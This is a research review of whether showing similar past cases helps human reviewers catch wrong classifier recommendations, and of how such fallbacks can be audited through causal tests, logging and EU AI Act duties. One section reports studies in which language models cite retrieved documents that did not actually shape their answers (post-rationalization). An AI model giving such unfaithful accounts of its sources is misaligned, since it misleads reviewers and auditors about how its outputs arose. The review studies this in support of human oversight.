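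Such a study would have to be much larger than most of those above. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent takes about 350 readings in each condition, even if every reading is independent. Rumberger and colleagues had 144, and Böttcher and colleagues had 28. If the trigger refers one case in five, researchers would need about 1,750 ordinary cases to find 350 uncertain ones, or fewer if several readers judge each case. Doctors would need to read only the uncertain cases, because the classifier can sort them first.

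## Do similar cases help reviewers catch a wrong recommendation?

The doctors in the reader studies saw similar cases without a recommendation. Many systems show both, and the reviewer must accept or reject the recommendation. In several experiments, seeing similar cases made people accept more recommendations, both right and wrong. Cases seem to help people catch errors when the display includes information that differs between right and wrong recommendations, such as the classifier's mistakes on similar cases.

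### How accuracy can rise while more errors get through

Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, means rejecting a correct recommendation. Total accuracy counts both mistakes together, so a display that reduces under-reliance by more than it increases over-reliance will look like an improvement.

In an invented example, a bank sends analysts 2,000 transfers that its classifier is uncertain about, and they decide whether each one is fraudulent. The classifier's recommendation is right for 1,400 transfers and wrong for 600. When the bank adds similar cases to the screen, the share of right recommendations that analysts accept rises from 85 to 95 per cent, but the share of wrong ones they detect falls from 60 to 50 per cent.

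| | Recommendation only | Recommendation plus cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 1,190 | 1,330 |
| Right recommendations rejected (under-reliance) | 210 | 70 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 360 | 300 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (over-reliance) | 240 | 300 |
| Correct decisions | 1,550 (77.5%) | 1,630 (81.5%) |

Showing similar cases raises accuracy by four percentage points. Reviewers reject 140 fewer right recommendations but accept 60 more wrong ones. The display therefore does more harm than good if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than 140/60, or about 2.3 times, as harmful as rejecting a right one.

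The analysts are also no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. A simple measure of this is:

acceptance gap = share of right recommendations accepted − share of wrong recommendations accepted

The gap between acceptance of right and wrong recommendations is 85 − 40 = 45 points without the cases and 95 − 50 = 45 points with them. The display is purely persuasive because it raises acceptance of both equally, and accuracy rises only because most of the recommendations are right. If a share *w* of recommendations is wrong, raising acceptance of all recommendations by 10 points changes accuracy by 10 × (1 − 2*w*) points. Accuracy rises by 9 points when 5 per cent are wrong and by 4 points when 30 per cent are wrong, but falls by 2 points when 60 per cent are wrong. A persuasive display will therefore look better in an experiment on ordinary cases than in one on the uncertain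 cases that reach a fallback.

These measures don't account for what the reviewer would have decided alone. An analyst who accepts a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without it. Some researchers therefore ask people for an answer both before and after they see the recommendation. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, use two measures of this kind, which Schemmer and colleagues developed. They measure how often people with a wrong first answer switch to right advice, and how often people with a right first answer keep it when the advice is wrong.

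Researchers have not settled on one way to measure reliance on AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use advice from AI systems. Ten took the traditional approach of measuring only whether the final decision follows the advice, and another ten used measures like Schemmer and colleagues'. Experiments can therefore report different amounts of over-reliance even if people behaved the same way.

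### Neighbours that make errors more convincing

Casolin and colleagues asked 274 people to identify birds in 12 photographs, with a reference picture of each species. Participants gave a first answer, saw a classifier's suggestion, and could then change their answer. The suggestion was right for seven photographs and wrong for five. One group saw only the suggestion. Another also saw the two training images nearest to the photograph in the classifier's embedding, shown without labels.

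| | Suggestion only | Suggestion and two similar images |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 59.7% | 58.1% |
| Final answer right | 66.9% | 65.4% |
| Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 88.8% | 79.3% |

Accuracy rose by 7.2 points in the first group and 7.3 in the second, so the images made no difference to accuracy. But people who saw the images followed correct advice more often and also gave up their own correct answers more often. The size of the second effect is uncertain. The statistical test combined this group with another that saw the same images with important features highlighted. The combined group kept a correct answer less often than the suggestion-only group, by between 1.0 and 24.6 points. Casolin and colleagues chose their comparisons after collecting the data.

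The images gave participants little reason to change their minds. For six of the seven right suggestions and four of the five wrong ones, both images showed the species the classifier had suggested. By the Bayes argument about selection rules, seeing two such images should have raised a participant's confidence in the suggestion only from 58 to 60 per cent.

In a second task, Casolin and colleagues asked people to guess what the classifier would suggest for new photographs. When the suggestion was wrong and both similar images matched it, people who saw the images guessed the suggestion 33.6 percentage points more often than people who saw only highlighted features. The images made the classifier's output easier to predict, but that doesn't help people judge whether the output is right. Casolin and colleagues warn that good examples can mislead people into accepting wrong suggestions.

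The effect may be greater for people who know more. In this experiment, explanation styles differed in effect only among people whose first answers were at least as accurate as the classifier's, and the evidence for these differences is weak. These people also started with more right answers that they could change to wrong ones. Casolin and colleagues cite a similar result from Morrison and colleagues, who used the same collection of bird photographs with participants of varying expertise. Experts were more easily misled when a wrong suggestion came with good examples. Examples that disagreed with the suggestion were also particularly deceptive, perhaps because people used the examples' accuracy to judge whether to trust the classifier.

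In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) found a similar effect in a larger experiment with a different design. They showed people a photograph and a classifier's label for it, and asked whether the label was right. They analysed 709 submissions, about half for birds and half for everyday objects. Each person judged 30 photographs, drawn from a set in which half the labels were wrong.

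Everyone saw the classifier's confidence and a few reference pictures of the class it predicted. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw plain neighbours, which were up to five of the nearest training images from the predicted class. A third also saw images from that class that the system had ranked by comparing small patches, with boxes marking five patches in the photograph and the patches they matched. The last two columns of the table show accuracy in the experiment and what it would have been if only 15 per cent of the labels had been wrong and acceptance rates had stayed the same.

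| Display for birds | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Acceptance gap | Accuracy with 50% of labels wrong | Accuracy with 15% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No similar images | 89.9% | 41.2% | 31.1 points | 65.5% | 82.6% |
| Plain neighbours | 96.3% | 33.2% | 29.5 points | 64.8% | 86.8% |
| Neighbours with marked patches | 86.0% | 53.5% | 39.4 points | 69.7% | 81.1% |

Plain neighbours raised acceptance of right labels by about 6 points and of wrong ones by 8, much as in the invented bank example. The marked patches widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong labels. However, the classifiers were about 85 per cent accurate on birds, and if the sample had contained that share of right labels, accuracy would have been highest with the plain neighbours and lowest with the marked patches.

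The groups also judged different photographs, because each display had its own classifier. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from how obvious the errors were.

On everyday objects, the group without similar images did best, rejecting about 71 per cent of wrong labels, compared with about 56 per cent in the group with plain neighbours. People can usually recognise such objects unaided, so the images added little and could still mislead. In one case, a classifier labelled a tow truck as a cab. Everyone who saw no similar images rejected the label, but three of the six people who saw them accepted it. The paper gives the number of people without similar images as three in one place and six in another. With so few viewers, the case only illustrates how convincing neighbours can hide an obvious error.

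### Showing where the classifier went wrong before

The system usually shows a past case with its recorded outcome. It can also show what the classifier predicted for that case, so the reviewer can see whether the classifier has made mistakes on similar inputs.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Their 26 participants, most experienced with machine learning, either judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or chose a person's profession from an online biography. They first decided 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases again with a classifier's prediction, which was right for ten and wrong for six. For half the cases, the screen also showed the two nearest training cases, each with the classifier's prediction and the true answer, and for the other half it showed how much each feature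 had contributed to the prediction.

People were right about 71 per cent of the time on both tasks when they saw similar cases. They had been right 60 to 61 per cent of the time on their own, and the classifier was right on 62.5 per cent of these cases. Copying the true answers of the nearest cases would have given 63 per cent for income and 60 per cent for professions, so people must have done more than copy. People who saw feature contributions were right 60.6 per cent of the time for income and 64.4 per cent for professions.

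No group saw the recommendation without an explanation, so the improvement over working alone combines the effects of the recommendation and the cases. Nearly all of the improvement came from accepting correct predictions. When the prediction was wrong, people did about as well with the similar cases as they had alone.

That average hides two opposite effects. Chen and colleagues' counts for the two tasks together include 78 decisions in which the classifier was wrong and people saw similar cases:

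| Classifier's predictions for the two similar cases | Decisions | Right answers alone | Right answers with the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 33 | 39% | 27% |
| One right, one wrong | 22 | 45% | 23% |
| Both wrong | 23 | 65% | 87% |

When the classifier had been wrong about both similar cases, people corrected more of its errors than they had avoided when working alone. When it had been right about at least one, they corrected fewer. Seeing the similar cases thus made people more wary of some wrong predictions and more trusting of others.

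The warning was also reliable here, because in the 130 decisions where the classifier's prediction was right, the classifier had never been wrong about both similar cases. A larger set would surely contain exceptions. The numbers in the table are small, and each person contributed several decisions, so the percentages are rough. Chen and colleagues also caution that the link between past errors and people's corrections is only a correlation.

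Participants' comments as they worked support the link. Most became eager to discredit a prediction once they noticed that the classifier had been wrong about both similar cases. When it had been wrong about only one, they compared the details more carefully. For one participant, the similar cases drew attention to a clue in the new biography. All three biographies mentioned sophisticated art venues, and the two similar ones were of professors, so the participant rejected the prediction "teacher".

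Participants didn't necessarily prefer the display that helped them. Eleven favoured the feature contributions, but seven of them had been more accurate with similar cases.

A bank could add this information by storing the classifier's recommendation with every past transfer. An analyst would then learn more from "fraud, but the classifier recommended release" than from "fraud" alone. The recommendation must date from before the classifier trained on that transfer, because classifiers often reproduce the outcomes of their training cases, and a later prediction could hide the weakness the analyst needs to see.

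Two cases are also a small sample of the classifier's record. If it classifies 60 per cent of transfers correctly in some region of the case base, it will be correct on both of two independent neighbours 36 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Chen and colleagues' results suggest that analysts would find two correct neighbours reassuring. The screen could instead show two cases in full along with the classifier's record on the nearest 20, for example "12 of 20 correct", which would make two correct neighbours less misleading.

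Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, tested a display that could not give such a warning. In their experiment, 782 participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and 561 predicted the main type of tree in an area of forest. Each person made 32 predictions, answering once before and once after seeing the classifier's prediction. Some groups saw the classifier's prediction alone, and others also saw one of four kinds of explanation, including nearest neighbours. According to Chen and colleagues, Wang and Yin chose only neighbours that the classifier had predicted correctly, always one from the predicted class and one from the other, so participants could never see the classifier make a mistake.

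In Casolin and colleagues' summary, explanations based on features helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones, but neighbours did not. This is evidence that showing neighbours didn't help, but not that it made people worse at detecting errors than seeing the prediction alone.

### Rival classes and easier comparisons

Wang and Yin's display also suggests that including a case from a rival class may not be enough. Chen and colleagues suspect that choosing one correctly predicted case from each class sometimes produced cases that weren't very similar to the new one. A reviewer learns little from comparing a defendant with two people who are very different from the defendant. Leaving a class's place on the screen empty when it has no close case, as recommended earlier, would avoid this.

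*PCNN* tests rival classes more directly. In its experiment, people saw a classifier's label for a bird with five neighbours, and accepted or rejected the label. One display took all five neighbours from the predicted class. The other took one from each of several likely classes, so that a person could find a better match under a different label. The researchers selected 300 right and 300 wrong predictions, gave each participant a random 30, and hid the classifier's confidence. *PCNN* reports that people were more accurate with the second display. Greater acceptance alone could not have produced that gain, because with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, it would have lost as much accuracy on wrong labels as it gained on right ones.

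Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues that also supports showing examples from more than the predicted class. Participants saw typical examples of each class and rated how similar they were to the new image. They accepted fewer wrong predictions than with feature-based explanations. The rating task may have contributed, because it made people compare the images before deciding.

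Nguyen and colleagues' marked patches make such comparisons easier. To test the marks separately, they showed other participants the same kind of neighbours from the same classifier with the boxes hidden. The difference on birds was considerable:

| Neighbours chosen by patch comparison | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches not marked | 92.7% | 38.8% | 31.4 points |
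| Patches marked | 86.0% | 53.5% | 39.4 points |

A second version of the method, which matches patches differently, widened the gap by a similar amount, from 28 to 35 points. With marks, a person can compare the wing in the photograph with the wing in a past image without first working out which parts to look at. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that people become suspicious when a box marks irrelevant background. That suspicion probably explains why people rejected some of the correct labels. But general suspicion would make people accept fewer labels, whether correct or wrong, so it doesn't explain the wider gap.

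In one example, the classifier labelled a phoebe, a small flycatcher, as another flycatcher species. All four people who saw the neighbours without marks accepted the error, and all three who saw them with patches marked rejected it. Nguyen and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the benefit, so it deserves no more weight than the tow truck example. On everyday objects, the marks made no significant difference.

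Ease of comparison matters because reviewers have limited time. Casolin and colleagues describe five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who argue that people weigh the effort of checking a recommendation against the risk of just accepting it. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easier to understand, and people used explanations more when accurate decisions earned a higher reward. For a reviewer who would otherwise accept the recommendation, the reasoning can be written as a rule:

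check the cases if the effort costs less than (chance that the recommendation is wrong) × (chance that checking reveals the error) × (cost of the error)

Suppose a wrong recommendation does 10 units of harm, and an analyst who reads similar cases catches half of all errors. If 30 per cent of recommendations are wrong, reading the cases prevents an average of 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5 units of harm per recommendation. If 5 per cent are wrong, it prevents 0.25 units. An analyst who counts the effort of reading as equal to 1 unit of harm should read the cases when the error rate is 30 per cent and skip them when it is 5 per cent.

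This gives some reason to hope that people would use similar cases more carefully in a fallback than in experiments on ordinary inputs. People would need to know that the fallback handles uncertain predictions. The cases would also have to be able to reveal an error, which is less likely if the search covers only the predicted class.

### What happens when the classifier is uncertain?

Nguyen and colleagues' results can be split by the classifier's confidence, which makes them close to a test of retrieving similar cases only when a prediction is uncertain. The table covers the predictions that people would review if the classifier decided about 80 per cent of images itself. The classifiers measured confidence in different ways, so their thresholds differ, and the share of images they would decide themselves ranges from 79 to 83 per cent.

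| Display | People's accuracy on uncertain labels: everyday objects | People's accuracy on uncertain labels: birds |
|---|---|---|
| No similar images | 80.8% | 54.6% |
| Plain neighbours | 68.0% | 47.3% |
| Neighbours chosen by patches, no marks | 73.7% | 51.9% |
| The same kind of neighbours with marks | 73.4% | 62.9% |

Showing similar images without marked patches gave the worst results on both tasks. Marked patches helped with birds, but on everyday objects they left people less accurate than those who saw no similar images. What a fallback should show may therefore depend on how well reviewers can judge the input on their own. An experienced analyst may do better without similar cases when the kind of transfer is familiar, but may need help comparing them when it is unfamiliar.

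These figures mainly measure how well people detect errors, because the experiment included far more wrong labels than a working system would produce. In the group without similar images, 546 of the 630 judgements on uncertain bird labels were about wrong labels, so someone who rejected every label would have been right 87 per cent of the time. In ordinary use, only about half of the uncertain labels would be wrong, and accepting the right ones would matter as much as rejecting the wrong ones.

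Showing people a low confidence score did not make them reject most errors. When confidence was below 0.35, where all but one of the 89 labels were wrong, people in the same group were right in 76 per cent of judgements. Across all scores below 0.75, they were right only 55 per cent of the time. They seem to have noticed very low scores but still accepted many errors at moderate ones.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accurate the combined system would be if the classifier decided the cases where its confidence was high and people decided the rest. They compared it with a rule that uses no people, accepting every label above a confidence threshold and rejecting every label below it. On everyday objects, the combined systems were better by 2.1 points on average. On birds, the average difference was only 0.02 points, with a loss of 0.74 for plain neighbours and a gain of 0.77 for marked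 patches. On both tasks, the combination without similar images was the most accurate, partly because its classifier was slightly more accurate.

The estimates for people are based on accuracy in the experiment, which had a larger share of wrong labels than an ordinary stream of uncertain images would. They therefore give too much weight to detecting errors and too little to accepting right labels. Plain neighbours led people to accept nearly every right label, so they would probably do better in practice than the estimate suggests, though they would still let more errors through.

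### Which results have other researchers repeated?

Ford and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues, and Casolin and colleagues all found that neighbours from a model's own embedding can make its errors seem more acceptable to people. Their participants rated handwritten digits, judged proposed labels and named birds, so the effect isn't limited to one task. But all three studies used images, and the two bird experiments drew on the same photo collection. The results may not carry over directly to bank transfers or medical records, where a reviewer can look up a specific fact such as an account number.

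Other experiments have not found this harm. Casolin and colleagues mention an image study by Humer and colleagues in which examples helped people identify wrong advice, and a clinical study by Du and colleagues that found no significant difference in acceptance between examples and feature contributions. Results are also mixed for attempts to improve reliance in general. In a review by Raees and Papangelis of research up to 2025, seven studies reported a positive effect, five a negative one and six no explicit effect. These attempts include many methods besides similar cases, so the counts don't show how often cases help. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies.

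The evidence that showing the classifier's past errors helps is weaker, because it comes from Chen and colleagues' 26 participants. Casolin and colleagues also displayed two neighbours, but they deliberately left out the true answers and the classifier's predictions. Their result fits the idea that this information was what helped people in the earlier experiment. But the tasks differed, and Chen and colleagues had asked people to think aloud, which may have made them study the cases more closely than a busy reviewer would. A bank that already stores its classifier's past recommendations could test the idea cheaply by showing them to only some of its analysts.

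## What must be recorded and tested before such a fallback can be called auditable?

A reviewer can use similar cases to judge an output only if the fallback meets four conditions. The cases must have influenced the output, and their recorded outcomes must be correct and current. The reviewer must know that the fallback is active and which cases it left out. An auditor must be able to repeat the search later. A system can meet some of these conditions but not others, so each needs its own check. Only a trial with reviewers can show whether a system that passes every check helps people catch errors.

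| Check | Example of a failure | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Did the cited cases produce the output? | A neural network makes the prediction, and the system looks up similar cases afterwards | Delete or relabel the cited cases and run the system again |
| Are the recorded outcomes correct and current? | A transfer on file as fraud was legitimate | Recheck a sample of the cases that reviewers see |
| Does the reviewer know that the fallback is active and what it left out? | The screen looks the same whether or not the fallback is active | Ask reviewers during their work |
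| Can an auditor repeat the search? | The bank has replaced the embedding since the decision | Replay logged decisions and compare the results |

### Did the cited cases produce the output?

The same question arises for language models that cite documents. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. In their example, a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a retrieved document that agrees. They call this post-rationalization. A reader cannot detect it from the answer and citation, which would look the same if the model had relied on the document. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls the causal influence of cited documents a critical assumption that remains unverified.

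An auditor can test the assumption by changing the cases:

1. Record the output and the cases that the system cited for it.
2. Delete those cases and run the system again.
3. Restore them with their recorded outcomes reversed, and run it once more.
4. Repeat the deletion and the reversal with the same number of cases chosen at random.

effect of the cited cases = share of outputs that change without them − share that change without the random cases

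If the auditor draws the random cases from the whole case base, deleting them will change almost nothing, because the system would probably never have retrieved them. For a language model, a fairer comparison is to delete cases that the model received but did not cite. The auditor should also rerun the system with nothing changed, because a language model can answer the same input differently. The table gives invented results for 200 uncertain transfers.

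| Change | Decisions that differ from the original |
|---|---|
| None | 10 (5%) |
| Two uncited cases deleted | 16 (8%) |
| Two cited cases deleted | 60 (30%) |
| Outcomes of two uncited cases reversed | 20 (10%) |
| Outcomes of two cited cases reversed | 90 (45%) |

Deleting the cited cases has an effect of 30 − 8 = 22 percentage points, and reversing their outcomes has an effect of 35 points. If deleting the cited cases had changed only 9 per cent of decisions, the reviewer could have learned almost nothing from the citations about how the model reached its decisions.

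A small effect can have other causes. If the case base contains near-copies of a cited case, the search may replace it with one of them, so the auditor should delete the whole group. Yao and colleagues also found that past outcomes and past facts can push a model in opposite directions, so deleting a case may change little even when the model used both. The auditor can avoid that problem by reversing the outcome and keeping the facts.

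Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show that such a test can mislead without a comparison. They had a small language model answer questions from five passages and cite one passage per sentence. They then copied four words from an answer into a passage that the model had not cited for that sentence, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and had cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article was still among the passages.

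On three collections of questions based on Wikipedia, the model moved its citation to the altered passage for 145 of 1,123 sentences (13 per cent). On a fourth collection, based on web pages, it did so for 3 per cent of sentences. The added words must have caused these changes, because the model had not cited the passage for the same sentence before they were added.

In another version, Khan and Bhuyan put the words into a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Because they selected only passages with a citation, 100 per cent of the answers cited the passage without the added words. With the words added, 79 to 90 per cent did, so this high rate is not, on its own, evidence of post-rationalization.

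Wallat and colleagues, who used a much larger model and made no such comparison, reported that up to 57 per cent of citations were post-rationalized. Both studies measure how easily planting matching words changes a citation, so the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary use could be higher or lower.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained with rewards for correct answers. None showed a measurable improvement over the original in how faithfully it cited cases, though the test was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. A developer therefore can't assume that a more accurate model will also cite the cases it used.

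### Cases that decide and cases that accompany a prediction

In a vote among neighbours, the cases produce the output by design. For the bank's original transfer, the weighted fraud share was 14/26, or 0.54. If the system doesn't fill the empty place, removing transfer A lowers the share to 4/16, or 0.25, and removing transfer B raises it to 14/21, or 0.67. The label stays "fraud" without B, so an auditor who looked only at labels would miss B's influence. The auditor can calculate all this from the voting formula without rerunning the system.

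In a twin system, by contrast, a neural network makes the prediction, and a separate case-based system uses weights taken from the network to find similar cases that explain it. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) credits Kenny and Keane with introducing the approach in 2019 as a general way to explain neural networks. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) excludes from its definition systems in which the network only supplies features or weights and the case-based part makes the prediction. This distinction matters for the causal check because, if an auditor deletes the neighbours from a twin's case base, the explanation changes but the network's prediction stays the same.

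The neighbours may still have influenced the network if they were among its training cases. To test that, the auditor would have to retrain the network once without them and once without a random set of cases, then compare the results. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and removing a handful of cases from many thousands will usually have too little effect to measure.

Twin systems can also make errors look well supported, as in Ford and colleagues' digit experiments. The method weights the network's internal values by their connection to the predicted class, so it finds neighbours that the network also places in that class. A developer who knows the right answer can use these neighbours to see how a mistake arose, but a reviewer who doesn't know it sees only support for the mistake.

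Other explanations are also separate from the process that produced the output. Wallat and colleagues describe citations as unfaithful by design if a system searches for them after writing the answer, and the original version of AF-CBA could justify any prediction it received. A screen that uses any of these methods should label the cases "found after the prediction". Reviewers can still compare these cases with the new one, but should not mistake them for the reasons behind the output.

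### Are the recorded outcomes correct and current?

A case can cause an output and still be wrong. The false approvals in Yao and colleagues' Steam example would have passed the causal check because they led the model to approve the refund.

An auditor should check the recorded outcomes by sampling the cases that reviewers see instead of the whole case base. Suppose 2 per cent of a bank's stored transfers have the wrong outcome recorded. If these are mostly the kind of transfer the classifier is uncertain about, they could make up 15 per cent of the cases analysts see. The auditor can draw the sample from the log of retrieved cases, so that a transfer shown 300 times is 300 times as likely to be picked as one shown once. Whoever rechecks an outcome should use evidence from outside the system and should not see the recorded outcome.

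Sample size limits what an error-free result can establish. If *n* independently drawn cases contain no errors, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit for the error rate is about 3/*n*. A hundred correct cases are therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 3 per cent, and 300 with up to 1 per cent.

The bank also needs to keep the old outcome when it corrects a record. Suppose it records transfer A as fraud in March and finds in June that the payment was legitimate. An analyst working in July needs the corrected outcome, but an auditor examining a decision from April needs the old one, because that is what the analyst saw in April. If the bank keeps both outcomes and logs the neighbours used in each decision, it can find every decision that used A, repeat the vote with the corrected outcome, and reopen those that change. Without the log, it can use the correction only for future transfers.

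### Does the reviewer know that the fallback is active?

Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (*Prioritize, Don't Decide*, 2026) audited a tool they had deployed at a national platform for academic vacancies and found a fallback that could stay active without anyone noticing. The tool orders applicants' CVs for a hiring committee to read, and the committee still makes every decision. Committee members label a few CVs as relevant or irrelevant, and a small classifier trained on these labels scores the rest.

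The classifier is unreliable when it has few examples, so the tool takes the average of the classifier's probability and a score for how closely the CV's text resembles the job posting. It does this while it has fewer than 20 labels, or while fewer than 20 per cent of the labels belong to the rarer class. This average is a fallback for a weak classifier, but it does not retrieve past cases.

The tool also had a button that suggested the next CV to label. Its first version chose the CV whose score was nearest the boundary between relevant and irrelevant. In simulations with 300 synthetic CVs, about 82 per cent of the CVs it chose were irrelevant. Relevant CVs never reached 20 per cent of the labels, so the blend was still active after 120 labels. When the simulated committee labelled CVs at random, the blend had switched off by the 24th label.

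The blend made the tool's priority levels much less accurate. After 60 labels chosen by the button, agreement with the true levels was 0.46 with the blend and 0.88 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The blend affected the reading order much less. After 120 labels, the order's correlation with the true levels was 0.91, compared with 0.95 for labels chosen at random. Mohammadi and colleagues note that their simulation left out part of the text score and therefore overstates the harm done by the blend. No real committee took part, so they could not measure whether members would have noticed anything wrong.

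They recommend that a fallback rule like this one report when it is active. A confidence score beside each CV would not have been enough, because the trigger depended on the balance of the labels, not on any one CV's score. The organisation should also monitor the fallback separately for each committee or branch. If a bank's fallback is active for 10 per cent of transfers in 95 branches and for every transfer in five others, and all the branches are equally busy, the overall rate is only 14.5 per cent, which might not alarm anyone.

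Reviewers also need to know about cases they aren't shown. Suppose 15 different past transfers lie within the bank's distance limit. The analyst isn't allowed to see six of them, and the system shows her the nearest five of the other nine. Four of these five were fraudulent, but all ten she doesn't see were legitimate. The screen could include a note that it shows 5 of 15 cases and that the other ten were legitimate, without revealing anything about the customers. It should also list any rule that removes cases by outcome or by whether the classifier got them right, because such a rule can remove all the evidence against a recommendation.

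People often overlook messages on a screen, so showing a notice doesn't mean analysts have noticed it. The bank can occasionally interrupt analysts and ask why the system referred the current transfer and whether it has left out any cases. If many can't answer, the notice isn't working.

### Can a later auditor repeat the search?

Suppose a customer complains eight months after the bank blocked a payment. An auditor enters the transfer into the system and gets five different neighbours, because the bank has since replaced the embedding and added thousands of cases. To reconstruct the original decision, the auditor needs a log with at least these items:

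| Logged item | What the auditor can't establish without it |
|---|---|
| Version of the classifier, and its score | Whether the prediction was uncertain at the time |
| Trigger value | Why the system used the fallback |
| Versions of the embedding and the search software | Why these cases counted as similar |
| Version of the case base, with outcomes as they then stood | Which cases the search could have found |
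| Identifier and distance of each retrieved case | Whether a repeated search gives the same result |
| Excluded cases, with the reason for each | Whether a filter removed contrary evidence |
| Cases and recommendation shown on the screen | What the reviewer knew |
| Reviewer's action, its time and any stated reason | Whether the reviewer followed or rejected the output |

A version number is useful only while that version is available. When Mohammadi and colleagues wanted to generate a second set of synthetic CVs, the provider no longer offered the language model that had written the first. A bank that uses an outside model may also lose access to it, so the bank should store the model's complete input and output. It should also store the identifiers of the neighbours, even if it keeps every version of the case base, because many fast search programs find the nearest cases only approximately,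 and rebuilding the index can change their results. If the bank has to erase a customer's record, it can leave a marker in the log so that the missing case doesn't look like a failed search.

The bank can test the log before anyone complains. Each month it could replay 100 past decisions and compare the neighbours, distances and outputs with the logged ones. If three don't match, it should find out why while the staff who changed the system still remember what they did.

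An auditor may also need proof that nobody has altered the log, a problem that Help Net Security raises in *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*. One solution is to store a short code with each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous entry's code. Anyone who later edits an entry would have to recalculate every following code, and a copy of the latest code held outside the bank would reveal the change.

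The European Union's AI Act has general rules on logging and oversight for systems it classes as high-risk (its articles are cited here from the European Commission's edition). Under *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article specifically requires a record of the reference database only for remote biometric identification, so it doesn't expressly require other systems to log the cases they retrieve. Under *Article 26*, organisations that use a high-risk system must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, which would not have been long enough for the complaint in the example. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Article 14* requires systems to be designed so that these people can override an output and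 stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. An amending regulation postponed all these duties when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the Council of the European Union's text, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives recruitment and creditworthiness as examples of Annex III uses, and medical devices as an example of Annex I products. Systems already in use by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

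### The prediction and its explanation

An auditor could complete all four checks without learning whether the output helps anyone decide well. Bex and Prakken (2021) argue in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* that if an algorithm that predicts court decisions gives a judge any useful information about an individual case, that information is in the explanation, not the prediction.

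Their reason is that an algorithm's accuracy describes a whole class of cases. Suppose 80 per cent of people with an Italian first name are Italian. Someone who knows only that a man is called Giovanni can reasonably put the chance that he is Italian at 80 per cent. Once they learn that his surname is Dutch, that figure no longer applies. A judge who has read the file always knows more than the predicted outcome. Similarly, if a classifier is right about 70 per cent of uncertain transfers and recommends releasing one, an analyst who has just heard the account holder deny making it should not put the chance that it is legitimate at 70 per cent.

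Using predictions to make judges more consistent could entrench past errors. Bex and Prakken point out that if judges always followed the same algorithm, they would be perfectly consistent and its accuracy would rise to 100 per cent, because every new decision would copy its prediction. Nobody knows whether all the decisions it learned from were correct. Any errors would continue, and people might come to treat the predicted decision as the legally correct one. A case base can entrench errors too, as in the earlier example where missed frauds made each new group of transfers look safer.

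Bex and Prakken also point out that showing a judge similar cases is not yet a genuine legal explanation. An algorithm that compares texts may overlook a small difference in wording that is decisive in law. The judge needs to know which similarities and differences are legally relevant, and a list of similar cases doesn't provide that.

Their argument depends on the purpose of the decisions. They think most legal procedures aim at justice in the individual case. If the aim were instead to minimise errors in the long run, they would see no objection in principle to relying on an algorithm that demonstrably reduces errors. They give the example of a bank that wants to minimise its total losses on loans, while each customer wants the bank to consider their particular circumstances.

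The argument is also weaker where reviewers don't make good use of what they know. In Gassner and colleagues' study of skin images, a simple vote among the similar images was more accurate than most of the doctors, so the vote was valuable even without an explanation. When a classifier is uncertain about a bank transfer, the vote may be no better than the classifier, and the details of the similar cases then matter more.

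Bex and Prakken conclude that researchers need to test explanations on the people who make the decisions. Dutch researchers ran several such studies in the late 1980s and 1990s with civil servants who decided on social benefits. Bex and Prakken believe such studies have become rare partly because researchers now focus on measures that a computer can calculate automatically, such as accuracy.

### A trial with reviewers

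To test the bank's fallback, researchers would run the classifier on past transfers with independently confirmed outcomes and keep only those that activate the trigger. These should include the classifier's own mistakes in about their usual proportion, for example 30 per cent. Invented mistakes would be less realistic, because the search might not return the misleading neighbours that accompany real ones. The researchers should also remove the test transfers and any near-copies from the case base.

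They then assign analysts at random to five displays:

| Display | Purpose |
|---|---|
| New transfer only | Measures how well analysts judge without help |
| Recommendation | Shows whether the recommendation leads them into errors |
| Similar cases | Shows whether the cases help analysts who see no recommendation |
| Recommendation and similar cases | Shows what the cases add to the recommendation |
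| Recommendation and random cases from the predicted class | Shows whether any past cases would have the same effect |

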